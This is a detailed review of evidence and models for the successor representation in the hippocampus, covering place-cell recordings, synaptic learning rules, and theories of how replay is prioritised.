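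The clearest data come from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. Their odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,190 times higher after a reward change than after a transition change. The regression behind this figure allows for differences between individuals, which makes odds ratios larger than raw success rates would suggest, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. After a transition change, participants switched no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. Earlier evidence for the successor representation came from the same contrast between reward and transition changes.

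But the same people also passed policy revaluation, about as well as they handled ordinary reward changes. They had chosen the path that later became best on only about 1 per cent of learning trials, so predictions based on their own choices would hardly have included it. Musial and colleagues therefore considered a successor representation computed for a random policy, which includes every branch whether or not the person favours it. Participants might have formed one during the first four trials, when they had to take each path once. A version of this model that kept predictions for only four goals fitted better than a planner with separate learning rates (average scores of 141 and 148, where lower is better), and adding some model-free learning lowered the score to 129. These models were not in the preregistered plan, and Musial and colleagues say that the data do not settle the matter.

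The random-policy version is also hard to reconcile with the recordings. Place fields skew along a habitual route only if M depends on the animal's habits, but this version can explain how people pass policy revaluation only if M is independent of habits. A brain might hold both kinds of prediction, or the kind might differ between species and tasks. Without further argument, the two results can't be counted as support for a single matrix.

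*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared strategies more directly by testing nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The floor was a 10-by-10 grid of sections with a hidden goal, and the experimenters removed sections to create 25 layouts, each lasting ten trials. For each step a rat or person took, they calculated how likely a model-free, a model-based and a successor agent would have been to take it after following the same path.

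The successor agent best accounted for 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials. Its natural log-likelihood was higher than the model-based agent's by 538 for people and 225 for rats. With 250 trials per participant, the average trial was about 1.1 times as probable under the successor agent. This advantage was small but consistent across individuals in both species. People also showed some features of model-based planning in the first trials on a new layout.

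The strength of this evidence depends on the model-based agent used for comparison. That agent searched for optimal routes and reached the goal more often than either species in the early trials of a layout. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead, or forgot parts of the map, would make more mistakes and might fit the behavior better. The experiment also measured only paths, so it cannot show that the successor matrix stored by the best-fitting agent is located in the hippocampus.

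### Patterns in the human brain

Stachenfeld and colleagues compared their model with two brain imaging studies of the human hippocampus. In the first, Schapiro and colleagues showed people a series of fractal pictures, ordered by a random walk through a network in which the pictures formed clusters with only a few links between them. Hippocampal activity patterns became more alike for pictures in the same cluster. The rows of M for these pictures are also alike, because pictures in the same cluster tend to precede the same successors. In the second, Deuker and colleagues used a virtual city in which teleporters joined some distant locations, so that travel time no longer matched distance. Hippocampal patterns were more similar for locations that were closer in space and for locations that were closer in travel time, and each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other.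 The successor model reproduced this result too.

Any memory that links events close in time would give similar results. The temporal context model, an established theory of memory, does this by binding each item to a running average of recent experience. Stachenfeld and colleagues note that this model is mathematically close to the successor representation.

In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) had people repeatedly watch a sequence of four items, A, B, C and D. When people then saw one item from the middle, the hippocampus and early visual cortex both showed activity for the items that follow it but not for those before it. A successor representation would explain this, but so would a chain of one-step links that the brain runs through quickly. The pattern is also less distinctive of the hippocampus because it appears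 in visual cortex too.

Mehrotra and Dubé describe an imaging study of virtual navigation by Brunec and Momennejad in which the range of prediction varied along the length of the hippocampus and was always longer in the prefrontal cortex. Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, interprets this as evidence that the brain keeps several successor representations with different discount factors. The hippocampal gradient is consistent with recordings in rodents, where place fields grow larger along the same axis.

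Plans for a particular goal are harder to explain with the simplest version. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* compares hippocampal patterns with a successor representation for random movement through a small maze. Its predictions from a given starting point are the same wherever the person intends to go, but during planning, the recorded patterns were more alike for routes that shared a goal. Since a person heading for a goal does not move at random, the model could use a separate M for each goal, which would make its predictions depend on the goal. However, this would lose much of the efficiency that made M attractive.

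### Locked doors and moved barriers

The most direct test is to change which places connect without changing anything else. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues did this in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (2021), using four identical boxes arranged in a square and joined by doors that a rat could push open. Small locks at the top of each door could block it in one or both directions. A locked door looked and felt the same as an unlocked one until the rat pushed it. The experimenters rang a bell on one box at a time and threw food into it, so the rats alternated between foraging and travelling.

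The five rats learned quickly, pushing less on locked doors within the first quarter of a session, but their place cells hardly reacted. The researchers recorded 261 place cells in sequences of sessions where one door was locked and 161 in sequences where every door opened only one way. Place fields near the locked doors did not change in size, firing rate or position more than they did between two sessions with all doors open. When one door was locked, only 3 of 56 cells with fields near it showed a pattern that the lock could explain, no more than expected by chance. Most fields did not extend through the doors even when these were open.

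Duvelle and colleagues suggest that successor-like fields may appear only when an animal's behaviour is repetitive. A small calculation gives this reply some support. Suppose the long track, again with γ at 0.8, has a door between two positions. If the rat goes through the door as readily as it turns back, the cell for the position just beyond the door fires at half its peak rate on the near side. Locking the door cuts that rate to zero, a change that should be visible in recordings. But if the rat goes through on only one in twenty of its steps at the door, the rate on the near side is already only about 6 per cent of the peak, so locking the door changes it little. Rats that spend at least half a minute foraging in a box before moving on may be closer to the second case.

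However, if place cells carried so little information about the doors, the rats must have known about the locks by some other means. Saying that the place fields needed longer to adjust doesn't solve this problem, because the rats' behaviour had already changed. Duvelle and colleagues list other possible sources of the knowledge, including CA3 (another part of the hippocampus from CA1, where they recorded), the entorhinal and prefrontal cortex, and replay.

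Replay is a serious candidate for the hippocampal activity that carries a successor representation. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, found that replayed paths went around barriers after they were moved, although the place fields did not rearrange globally. Their later work on replay without ripples found that ripples accompany replay only when the replayed path crosses certain regions of the environment, and that these regions also adapt to barriers. Hippocampal activity therefore carries information about barriers, but more in the order in which cells fire at rest than in where they fire during movement. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a review, cautions that such replay may only reflect where the animal has recently been, and that the animal may not be able to plan with it.

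Theorists can also drop the assumption that place fields are columns of M. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* instead uses Piray and Daw's default representation, with one part for open space and a separate part for barriers. Its simulated replays adapted to three different layouts in turn without crossing a barrier. If place cells encoded only the open-space part, their fields could stay the same while replay changed. However, the model received the barriers' positions as input, so it does not explain how a rat would learn them.

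Place fields change in some recordings. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, a new detour caused strong changes in place-cell firing. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* reports that new place fields emerged after replay at a newly locked door, in a four-room maze whose doors locked halfway through the experiment. An average over many cells could miss a few such fields. The detour result is harder to interpret because a detour also changes the animal's path and often the shape of the space, each of which affects place cells by itself.

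The most useful experiment would be a version of Duvelle and colleagues' maze in which rats run a fixed route through one door hundreds of times before it locks. By then, cells with fields just beyond the door should also fire on the near side. If these cells encode a successor representation, that early firing should fade as the rats learn that the door no longer opens. A cell driven by boundaries should keep firing as before, because locking the door doesn't change how it looks.

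## How could neurons learn a successor representation from local signals?

A theory that places the successor matrix M in the hippocampus also has to explain how synapses there could learn it. The TD rule for M needs a separate error for each predicted state, and these errors can differ in sign. Suppose an agent has learned the chain from A through B to C with γ = 0.5, so that row A of M is (1, 0.5, 0.25). If it then finds a shortcut and steps straight from A to C, the error is −0.5 for B, which it skipped, and +0.25 for C, which it reached sooner than expected.

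Dopamine neurons are the best-known carriers of TD errors in the brain, but in the standard account they broadcast one signal about reward to many synapses. A single signal cannot weaken the prediction of B while strengthening the prediction of C. Bono and colleagues argue that the brain would need many such signals, or some way of turning one signal into many. Negative errors are also hard for dopamine neurons to signal, because the neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to fire less. Three circuit models published in 2023 avoid these problems by using only activity available at each neuron or synapse.

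### A recurrent network that settles on the answer

Fang and colleagues store the one-step transition probabilities in synapses and let the network's activity compute M from them. Each neuron represents one state. The neuron for the present state receives an input of 1, the others receive 0, and all of them can excite one another. Let x be the list of firing rates, φ the list of inputs, and J(i, j) the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. At each time step the rates change by

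Δx = −x + γJx + φ.

The term −x makes activity decay unless something renews it. The term γJx is the excitation from other neurons, and γ is now the network's gain, a factor that scales every recurrent connection equally. The rates stop changing when Δx = 0. Then x = γJx + φ, so (I − γJ)x = φ, and

x = (I − γJ)⁻¹φ.

If each connection strength equals the probability that the receiving neuron's state follows the sending neuron's state, x is the row of M for the present state. (J is the table T with its rows and columns exchanged, because the two notations list the starting state in different places.)

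In the chain, the connections from A to B and from B to C have strength 1. With a gain of 0.5, an input to A produces rates of (1, 0, 0), then (1, 0.5, 0), then (1, 0.5, 0.25), where they stay. Each round of excitation carries the prediction one step further. If the gain rises to 0.9, the same synapses produce (1, 0.9, 0.81). The gain therefore sets how far ahead the network predicts, and the network can change this horizon without learning.

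Russek and colleagues and Vértes and Sahani had already noted that a recurrent network could compute M this way. Fang and colleagues added a local rule for learning the connections:

ΔJ(i, j) = η[xᵢ(t) − Σₖ J(i, k)xₖ(t − 1)]xⱼ(t − 1).

The bracket compares neuron i's present activity with the recurrent input predicted from the previous moment's activity. Only synapses from neurons that were just active change. Suppose the connection from a fork to its left branch is 0.6, and ignore the activity that spreads to other neurons. The connection rises by 0.4η when the animal turns left and falls by 0.6η when it turns right. On average, these changes cancel when the connection's strength equals the probability of turning left. Fang and colleagues proved that the spreading activity does not alter this result in the long run, so the network learns T exactly if each state has its own input neuron and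 the network's activity stays stable.

The main difficulty is keeping the network stable. On a simulated ring-shaped track one metre long, learning failed when the gain exceeded 0.6, because activity amplified itself. Using neurons whose output levels off at high input raised the limit to about 0.8. Fang and colleagues also propose learning at low gain and predicting at high gain. In one simulation, a network that had learned at a gain of 0.4 computed M accurately at 0.9. They suggest that acetylcholine, a chemical that weakens recurrent connections and speeds up learning, could switch the hippocampus between the two modes. Errors in single steps also compound over long predictions. If every connection is 10 per cent too weak, a prediction ten steps ahead has 35 per cent of its correct strength.

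This network stores single steps, so it is a neural version of SR-MB and can adapt in the same way when a route closes. How quickly it adapts depends on the learning rate. To speed up early learning, Fang and colleagues made each neuron's learning rate fall as its past activity accumulated. Their simulations left out forgetting. Without it, after 100 trips through a door, the network would need about 100 blocked attempts to halve the connection's strength. They note that gradually forgetting old experience would keep the rate from falling so far.

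They also ran the model on the recorded paths of tufted titmice, small birds, foraging in an arena. The model's place fields matched the birds' fields in number and size better than those of a feedforward network trained by the usual TD rule. This is weak evidence for long-range prediction, because the match hardly changed with the gain and was best for particular input patterns that they found by searching. They suggest that a variable gain could also explain why place fields barely changed when Duvelle and colleagues locked doors, since fields computed at low gain extend only a short way through a door. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone can measure the gain separately.

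### Compressing the path into a theta cycle

In Fang and colleagues' simulations, the rule worked best when it linked spikes a few hundred milliseconds apart, longer than the window of standard spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). In *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, George, de Cothi and colleagues kept the shorter window and relied on the theta rhythm to bring the spikes closer together.

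While a rat runs, the electrical activity of its hippocampus oscillates about eight to ten times a second (the theta rhythm). As the rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle, an effect called phase precession. Cells whose fields the rat is leaving therefore fire earlier in a cycle than cells whose fields it is entering, so the firing sweeps from places just behind the rat to places just ahead. This sweep moves along the path much faster than the rat. A rat running at 16 centimetres a second takes about 0.6 seconds to travel between two field centres 10 centimetres apart. A sweep moving at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds, which is short enough for spike timing to affect learning.

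The model has two layers, CA3 and CA1, named after areas of the hippocampus. CA3 has many recurrent connections and sends its output to CA1. A synapse from a CA3 cell to a CA1 cell strengthens when the CA3 cell fires just before the CA1 cell and weakens when it fires just after. During learning, each CA1 cell fires only in response to its CA3 partner, which has the same place field. CA3 cells with fields slightly earlier on the route fire just before the CA1 cell in each sweep, so their synapses onto it strengthen. After learning, these CA3 cells make the CA1 cell fire before the rat reaches that cell's original field.

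George and colleagues compared these synapses with a successor matrix that TD learned for the same overlapping place fields, with predictions discounted over four seconds. The table gives the share of the TD matrix's variance that the synapses explained.

| Simulated environment | With phase precession | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5-metre ring, always run in one direction, 30 minutes | 87% | 63% |
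| 5-metre track, run back and forth, 30 minutes | 88% | 76% |
| Two rooms joined by a doorway, 2 hours | 74% | not reported |

On the ring, the synaptic weights accounted for half the variance after 2.5 minutes with phase precession and after 11.5 minutes without it. The measure compares the patterns in the two matrices and ignores their overall scale, so a high score does not mean every weight is correct. George and colleagues do not expect their rule to converge exactly to the TD solution.

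Without phase precession, cells became linked according to how much their fields overlapped, whichever way the animal ran. The resulting links resembled the successor representation of an animal that moves at random. George and colleagues note that many CA3 cells show little phase precession, and suggest that these cells might learn a map that does not depend on the animal's habits while others learn the current policy. This division could reconcile skewed place fields with people's success at policy revaluation.

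The rule cannot combine short predictions into longer ones, which limits how far ahead it can predict. George and colleagues roughly estimate that theta sweeps stretch a plasticity window of 35 milliseconds to about 1.1 seconds of running, with an uncertainty of 1.7 seconds. Some synapses in the model also change from excitatory to inhibitory, which real synapses do not do.

### Spikes during running and during replay

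In the model by Bono and colleagues, a CA3 layer projects to a CA1 layer, and each layer has one cell per state. The synapses between them come to store the successor matrix M itself. A synapse strengthens when a CA3 spike comes shortly before a CA1 spike, and each CA3 spike also weakens it in proportion to its current strength. The model uses the same plasticity rule for running and replay, and it can build long predictions from shorter ones.

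Suppose the animal runs from A to B, and the synapse from B's CA3 cell to C's CA1 cell is already strong. When the animal enters B, B's CA3 cell starts to fire and makes C's CA1 cell fire. A's CA3 cell stopped firing only a moment ago, so its synapse onto C's CA1 cell strengthens by an amount that depends on how strongly B already predicts C. The weakening subtracts part of A's old prediction of C. Together these changes amount to the TD error for that entry of M, with no separate neuron to signal it. The net change can be negative at one synapse and positive at another, so the shortcut from A to C, which needs errors of opposite sign, is no longer a problem.

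The animal's speed determines which kind of TD learning the synapses perform. The general method, TD(λ), has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each prediction is corrected using only the next prediction. At λ = 1, it is corrected using only the visits that actually follow, a method called Monte Carlo learning. If the animal spends a time d in each state and the plasticity window has a time constant τ, Bono and colleagues show that

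e^(−d/τ) = λγ.

With τ set to 60 milliseconds and each state lasting 100 milliseconds, the left-hand side is 0.19, which corresponds to γ = 0.89 and λ = 0.21. Slower movement brings λ close to 0. In replay, each state lasts about 7 milliseconds and each cell fires about one spike, which gives the same γ with λ = 1. The whole sequence fits in the plasticity window, so a spike from A's CA3 cell strengthens its synapses onto the CA1 cells for A, B and C in the ratio 1 to 0.89 to 0.79. These are the discounted visits, so learning them requires no intermediate prediction.

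Bono and colleagues proved that the average weight changes match TD(λ) if the strength of synaptic weakening and the external input to CA1 satisfy certain equations. When a simulated animal always ran in one direction along a four-state track, the weights followed the theoretical learning curves, with some noise from random spike times. The discount factor falls when the animal spends longer in a state and also changes with firing rates, so an animal that lingers in a state would learn different predictions from one that runs through it.

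Bono and colleagues used this model to compare learning from running with learning from replay on a three-state track, where a simulated agent moved left or right at random until it left the track. Learning from replay alone was fast at first, but the weights kept fluctuating because each sequence differed from the last. Learning from running alone was slower but ended with a smaller error. A mixture that began with mostly replay and gradually reduced it was both fast and accurate. Real animals also show more replay in new environments, although Bono and colleagues note that other theories, including model-based learning, could explain this.

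Replaying paths that the animal does not currently take can also change M. In another simulation, the agent received a shock at the end of a track, and in one condition it replayed the path to the shock each time it entered the dark half. Those replays raised the predicted visits to the shock site, so the dark half lost value and the agent began to avoid it. Without replay, the agent kept exploring the dark half, even with twice as many steps of experience. The researchers chose when replay occurred and which path it took, and they used the TD equations instead of spiking neurons for this simulation. The result therefore shows that such replays could produce avoidance, but it does not explain how a circuit would select them. The model also leaves out reverse replay.

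### When the order of spikes does not matter

To learn which way an animal usually goes, all three models need a plasticity rule that is sensitive to the order in which neurons fire. However, some recordings suggest that recurrent synapses in CA3 strengthen when two neurons fire close together in either order. In *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025) added a time-reversed term to Fang and colleagues' rule to work out what such synapses would learn. If the two terms have equal weight, the network learns a successor representation for the average of the forward and backward transition probabilities.

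A rat that always runs to the right on a ring moves one position right with probability 1, and in reverse it moves one position left with probability 1. Averaging the two gives a probability of one half in each direction, as in a random walk, so the network would learn symmetrical fields even though the rat never turns round. Keck and colleagues found that such fields in their model of CA3 shifted less with experience than fields in their model of CA1, which learned by an order-sensitive rule. Recorded fields also shift less in CA3 than in CA1. When both model areas used the order-sensitive rule, their fields shifted by about the same amount.

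Symmetry can help an agent generalise. Keck and colleagues trained agents to reach one goal in a grid for 400 episodes, then moved the goal and let them relearn only the rewards. Agents with the symmetric rule needed fewer steps on average to reach new goals, although their learning was more variable. They also predicted the way back along each familiar path, so they depended less on the old route. The advantage remained in a more complicated maze when some paths were blocked. In an environment with one-way connections, however, agents with the symmetric rule did worse than the others because they predicted impossible return journeys. Duvelle and colleagues found that rats quickly learned to use one-way doors, so the rats could not have relied on a symmetric map alone.

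### Plasticity over seconds

Recent recordings suggest that behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity does more to move place fields than the spike-timing process these models were built around. In this form of plasticity, a plateau potential, which is a long-lasting voltage signal in a neuron's dendrites, strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds of it. One plateau can be enough to create a place field. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent CA1 cells in mice acquired fields in a single lap. The new field begins before the place where the plateau occurred, and how far before depends on the animal's running speed. A field that anticipates a location therefore need not reflect an average over many visits, as a column of M would.

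Madar, Jiang and colleagues, in *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus* (2025), tested which rule could explain how existing place fields move. They used recordings of 2,235 fields in CA1 and 414 in CA3 from mice running through virtual tracks. Some fields moved backward, others moved forward, and many jumped within a few laps of appearing and then largely settled. In a simulated place cell with realistic firing rates, spike-timing plasticity produced only a few small, backward shifts. Higher firing rates made backward shifts common, but they were still too small. When the researchers let about 0.5 per cent of the cell's spikes trigger seconds-long plasticity in a new environment, and 0.2 per cent in a familiar one, the simulation reproduced most of the range of shifts in CA1. Mark Sheffield, the senior researcher, told The Transmitter that Hebbian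 plasticity, the family of rules that includes spike timing, is nearly "useless" for modelling these cells.

Other recordings provide similar evidence. Priestley, Bowler and colleagues (2022), in *Signatures of rapid plasticity in hippocampal CA1 representations during novel experiences*, found that seconds-long plasticity predicted how CA1 fields changed, and that signs of this plasticity were more common in new environments. Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, extended this evidence to representations of things other than place.

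Madar and colleagues inferred the plasticity rule from how fields moved and did not measure synapses directly. Their simulated cell also lacked phase precession, which George and colleagues' model depends on. They acknowledge that earlier work with phase precession had produced shifts as fast as those they recorded, but argue that lower, more realistic firing rates would reduce the effect. Phase precession would in any case mainly add steady backward movement, which would not explain the forward shifts and sudden jumps.

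The objection is also serious for Bono and colleagues' model. They had suggested that seconds-long plasticity might create new place fields, which spike timing would later shape into predictions, and Madar and colleagues' results concern that later stage. Any model that stores predictions in lasting changes to CA1 synapses faces a further difficulty. *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience* reports that fields which shifted on the first day in a new environment tended to return towards their original positions on the second, whereas synaptic changes that had gradually encoded M should last overnight.

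The hippocampus might still learn a successor representation. If a cell had plateaus at the same place on many laps, its strengthened inputs would reflect which positions usually precede that place, much as a column of M does. The seconds-long window would also remove the need to compress the path. But a working model would have to correct for how often the animal visits each position and explain what keeps the plateaus in the right place. The predictions might also be stored elsewhere. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* treats place cells as the input that identifies the state and puts the successor features in the subiculum, which receives hippocampal output. Successor features trained on real rodents' paths closely resembled the activity recorded there.

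### The state comes from outside

Each circuit receives the state as input. Fang and colleagues activate the neuron for the current position or supply a pattern computed from that position. George and colleagues drive their cells from the simulated animal's true location, and Bono and colleagues activate the cell for the state the animal has entered. Keck and colleagues assume that every state produces a different input. None of these circuits has to infer where the animal is, a separate problem that models of hidden-state inference address.

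If two places look the same and activate the same neuron, errors can spread to places that the animal recognises correctly. Suppose room X leads through a corridor to food, and room Y leads through an identical corridor to an empty room. The animal visits both rooms equally often, and γ is 0.5. Food is always two steps from X, so the correct entry of M is 0.25. But Fang and colleagues' network would learn that the corridor leads to food half the time, and would predict 0.125 from X. Bono and colleagues' model would make the same mistake when learning from slow running, because it corrects the prediction for X using the prediction for the corridor.

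Replay in their model would avoid this error at X if it reproduced the actual sequence from X through the corridor to the food, because the synapse from X would then learn 0.25 directly. Replay would not help inside the corridor, where the same neuron would still have to represent both places.

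## What does replay add when the state is known?

An agent that recognises every place can still have outdated predictions. The SR-TD agent failed the detour task because it could correct its predictions for the rest of the route only by walking it again. If it had stored its earlier steps, it could have learned from replaying them instead.

In the early 1990s, Richard Sutton built this idea into Dyna, a scheme for artificial agents. After each real step, a Dyna agent makes extra updates from transitions it has stored or generates from a learned model. A stored transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent applies the same learning rule to it as to a real step.

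When the food disappeared from the ten-position corridor, the value of the start began to fall only on the tenth run. A Dyna agent can make the same correction after the first run by replaying the step from the ninth position to the tenth, then the step from the eighth to the ninth, and so on back to the start. This takes nine replayed steps in that order, but an average of 81 if the agent draws steps at random. A step passes the correction back only if the value of the position ahead has already changed, so each draw has a one-in-nine chance of carrying the correction further back.

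### Repairing successor predictions offline

Russek and colleagues applied the same idea to successor predictions in their third agent, SR-Dyna. Its table H has a row and a column for each pair of a state and an action. The entry H(sa, s′a′) is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action a′ in state s′ after taking action a in state s. If w(s′a′) is the learned reward weight for each pair, the value of an action is

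Q(s, a) = Σ H(sa, s′a′) w(s′a′), summed over all pairs s′a′.

Between decisions, the agent draws stored transitions from s to s′ and updates the matching row:

H(sa, j) ← H(sa, j) + η[1(sa = j) + γH(s′a*, j) − H(sa, j)], for every pair j.

Here a* is the action in s′ that currently has the highest value, regardless of which action the agent took there in the past. This flexibility requires more memory, since a grid of 100 positions with four actions each has 400 state-action pairs, which gives H 160,000 entries, compared with 10,000 for M.

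In the chain from A through B to C, each state has only one action, so H is the same as M. After a barrier blocks the step from B to C, row B no longer predicts C, but row A still has an entry of 0.25 for it. If the agent then replays the step from A to B with the learning rate of 0.3 that Russek and colleagues used, one replay lowers the entry to 0.175, and ten lower it to about 0.007. If C holds a reward of 8, the value of A falls from 2 to about 0.06 without another visit to A. On a longer route, replay has to repeat this correction position by position. The agent's records also include old steps through the barrier's location, and replaying them would restore the mistaken prediction. SR-Dyna reduces this problem by drawing recent transitions more often.

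The choice of a* solves policy revaluation. At the fork F, the old policy usually turned left, so F was worth only 4.6 under that policy despite the new reward of 20 on the right. When SR-Dyna replays the step into F, it assumes a right turn, so it values F at 10 and chooses it over the alternative worth 6. Russek and colleagues had ruled out this use of rewards in SR-MB on anatomical grounds, but they allow it in SR-Dyna by assuming that replay can activate the brain's state predictions and reward values together. SR-Dyna's success depends on that assumption as much as on replay.

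Russek and colleagues compared SR-Dyna with Dyna-Q, which uses replay to update action values directly. In the simulations, the agents replayed 10 stored steps after every ordinary step. After learning of a change, they replayed either 10 or 10,000 more before the test.

| Agent | Steps replayed after the change | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-Dyna | 10,000 | passes | passes | passes |
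| SR-Dyna | 10 | passes | fails | fails |
| Dyna-Q | 10,000 | passes | passes | passes |
| Dyna-Q | 10 | fails | fails | fails |

A stored successor representation therefore reduces the replay needed when a reward appears, but not when a route closes. At 7 milliseconds per state, as in Bono and colleagues' replay model, ten thousand steps would take 70 seconds of continuous replay, or about 230 to 700 events of typical length. A rat might manage that over a long rest, but not while pausing at a wall. However, the agents drew their steps at random, and the corridor example suggests that a well-chosen order would require far fewer.

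Under SR-Dyna, an animal with too little time to replay should still adapt to a changed reward but fail when a route closes. The experiments that Russek and colleagues cite do not test this difference. In two of them, researchers suppressed sharp-wave ripples in resting rats, which then learned fixed mazes more slowly. In simulations, losing replay slowed both SR-Dyna and Dyna-Q. Human choices only partly match SR-Dyna. The low-risk drinkers in Musial and colleagues' study passed policy revaluation but did not adapt to changed transitions, whereas SR-Dyna needed extra replay for both.

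### Gain and Need

If the order of replay matters so much, an agent needs a rule for choosing the next step. Mattar and Daw proposed one in 2018, in a theory that Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, later extended to beliefs about an uncertain environment. The priority of a replayed update is the extra reward that the agent can expect from making it, and this is the product of two quantities:

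priority = Gain × Need.

Gain is the improvement in expected reward per visit to the updated state. Suppose an update changes the action values in state s from Q_old to Q_new, and so changes the policy there from π_old to π_new. Then

Gain = Σ π_new(a|s) Q_new(s, a) − Σ π_old(a|s) Q_new(s, a), summed over the actions a.

Gain uses the new values to score both policies, so it measures only the benefit of choosing differently. Need is the expected discounted number of future visits to s from the agent's current state, which is the successor representation's entry M(current state, s). The update changes behaviour only in s, so its total benefit is the benefit per visit (Gain) times the expected discounted number of visits (Need).

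Suppose the agent always takes the action it values most. At a distant fork, it currently takes an action worth 2, and replay would reveal that the other action is worth 6, for a Gain of 4. At a nearby fork, replay would move it from an action worth 5 to one worth 6, for a Gain of 1. The agent is sure to reach the nearby fork in two steps and the distant one in 22, so with γ at 0.9, their Needs are about 0.8 and 0.1. Gain times Need is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the distant update and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the nearby one, so the agent should replay the nearby step first. The order would reverse if the two forks swapped places.

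Surprising information can have zero Gain. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, learning that the better one is actually worth 3 does not change the agent's choice, so the Gain is zero. Learning that it is worth −2 makes the agent switch to the other action, for a Gain of 2. Under older priority rules in artificial intelligence, such as prioritised sweeping, the agent instead replays steps after any large prediction error, whether or not it would change a choice.

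Reverse replay follows from Gain. When an agent finds unexpected food at the end of a corridor, it can at first gain only by updating the step that leads to the food. After that update, it can gain by updating the step before, because that step now leads to a valuable place. Repeating this produces the efficient nine-step sequence from the corridor example. In an open space, Need also keeps the sequence on the path the agent expects to take again, since updates elsewhere would seldom be useful.

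When differences in Gain are small, replay runs forward because Need is highest near the agent and falls along its expected path. Single updates in forward order would carry little information back to the agent, so Mattar and Daw added a rule for extending a sequence. Each added step also updates the values of all the actions earlier in the sequence. They add up the Gains from these updates and multiply the sum by the Need of the last state.

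### What the priority rule explains in rats

Mattar and Daw simulated a linear track and a small field with obstacles. Their agent could replay 20 steps before each run and 20 after it. It learned faster than both an agent that replayed random steps and one that did not replay.

The simulated replay also matched the timing of forward and reverse replay in rats. In recordings by Diba and Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward events occurred before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse events occurred after one. In the model, Need dominates at the start, when the agent has a run ahead of it, and Gain dominates at the end, when the agent has just received a reward.

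Ambrose and colleagues provided a harder test by changing the reward at one end of a track. Rats produced more reverse replay after a larger reward and less after the reward disappeared, while forward replay hardly changed. If replay depended on the size of the prediction error, reverse replay would have increased in both cases. The simulated agent showed the same pattern as the rats because it had no better option than running the track, so learning that the reward was gone could not improve its choices.

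Learning about a danger should trigger replay when the agent can avoid it. Wu and colleagues gave rats a shock at one end of a track. The rats later stopped short of that end, but their place cells replayed the path into it. This suggests that replay does more than rehearse the path an animal is about to take. In the theory, the replay has Gain because the agent learns from it to stay away.

The same two quantities may explain why studies disagree about how experience affects replay. As an agent learns a track, it has less to gain from replay, so replay becomes rarer. Its path also becomes more predictable, so the remaining replay concentrates on the states it visits most. Recordings show both the decline in replay and this concentration.

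The theory describes which updates would be most useful, but not how a brain could find them. To calculate Gain, the agent has to know how an update would change its policy before making it, which Mattar and Daw admit is unrealistic. Need is easier because a brain with a successor representation already has it, but an outdated policy makes it unreliable. If a better reward appears off the usual route, the states leading to it may have almost no Need, and the agent would put off the updates that policy revaluation requires. Scoring each update on its own makes this worse, because the score doesn't include the value of later updates that the first one would make useful.

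### Choosing steps without calculating their benefit

Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, object that a brain could hardly test an update on its synapses for every stored memory without changing those synapses. Their model uses quantities that are easier to obtain. If the agent has just replayed step e₀, the priority of another stored step e is

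R(e | e₀) = C(e) × D(e | e₀) × [1 − I(e)].

C is the step's strength, which grows each time the agent takes the step, and more so if there is a reward at or near it. D is the step's similarity to the one just replayed, computed from the default representation so that it accounts for walls. I is inhibition, which jumps to 1 for every step that starts in the state just replayed, then shrinks by a tenth with each further step of replay. Suppose one candidate has strength 10, similarity 0.5 and no inhibition, so its priority is 5. Another has strength 20 and the same similarity, but its inhibition is 0.9, so its priority is 1. The agent draws the next step at random, favoring higher priorities. Inhibition therefore moves the sequence onward instead of letting it repeat the strongest memory.

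The direction of replay depends on how the model measures similarity. The default mode compares where two steps begin, so replay drifts between neighbouring places. The reverse mode favours steps that end where the last one began. After the step from the ninth position to the tenth, the best match is the step from the eighth to the ninth, so replay runs in reverse.

Diekmann and Cheng compared the default and reverse modes with no replay, random replay and Mattar and Daw's rule on a ten-position track, in a 10-by-10 open field and in a labyrinth of the same size. The reverse mode clearly beat random replay and nearly matched Mattar and Daw's rule, though it learned slightly more slowly. The default mode only slightly outperformed random replay. A combined version, which used the reverse mode more often after large prediction errors, learned about as well as the reverse mode alone. An agent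 in these environments could therefore get most of the benefit of a good replay order without calculating Gain.

The default mode learns slowly but reproduces findings from recordings that the reverse mode does not. In a familiar environment, it generates forward sequences before a run and reverse sequences after it. It can also join parts of separate paths into shortcuts, as Gupta and colleagues found in rats that experimenters had kept from taking them. In a large open space, both modes produced replay resembling a random walk, in which the distance covered grows with the square root of time (an exponent of 0.5). The default mode's exponent was between 0.47 and 0.57 across a wide range of settings, and Stella and colleagues found 0.45 to 0.53 in rats after foraging.

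The two theories explain the replay of the shock zone differently. Diekmann and Cheng point out that Wu and colleagues' rats had spent 74 per cent of their time in the dark half of the track, where they were later shocked. Diekmann and Cheng's model replayed paths into that half because the memories were strong, and the agent then learned to avoid it. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by shocking rats in a place they had seldom visited. If memory strength alone determined replay, the rats should rarely replay the path there, whereas a large Gain could still make replaying it worthwhile.

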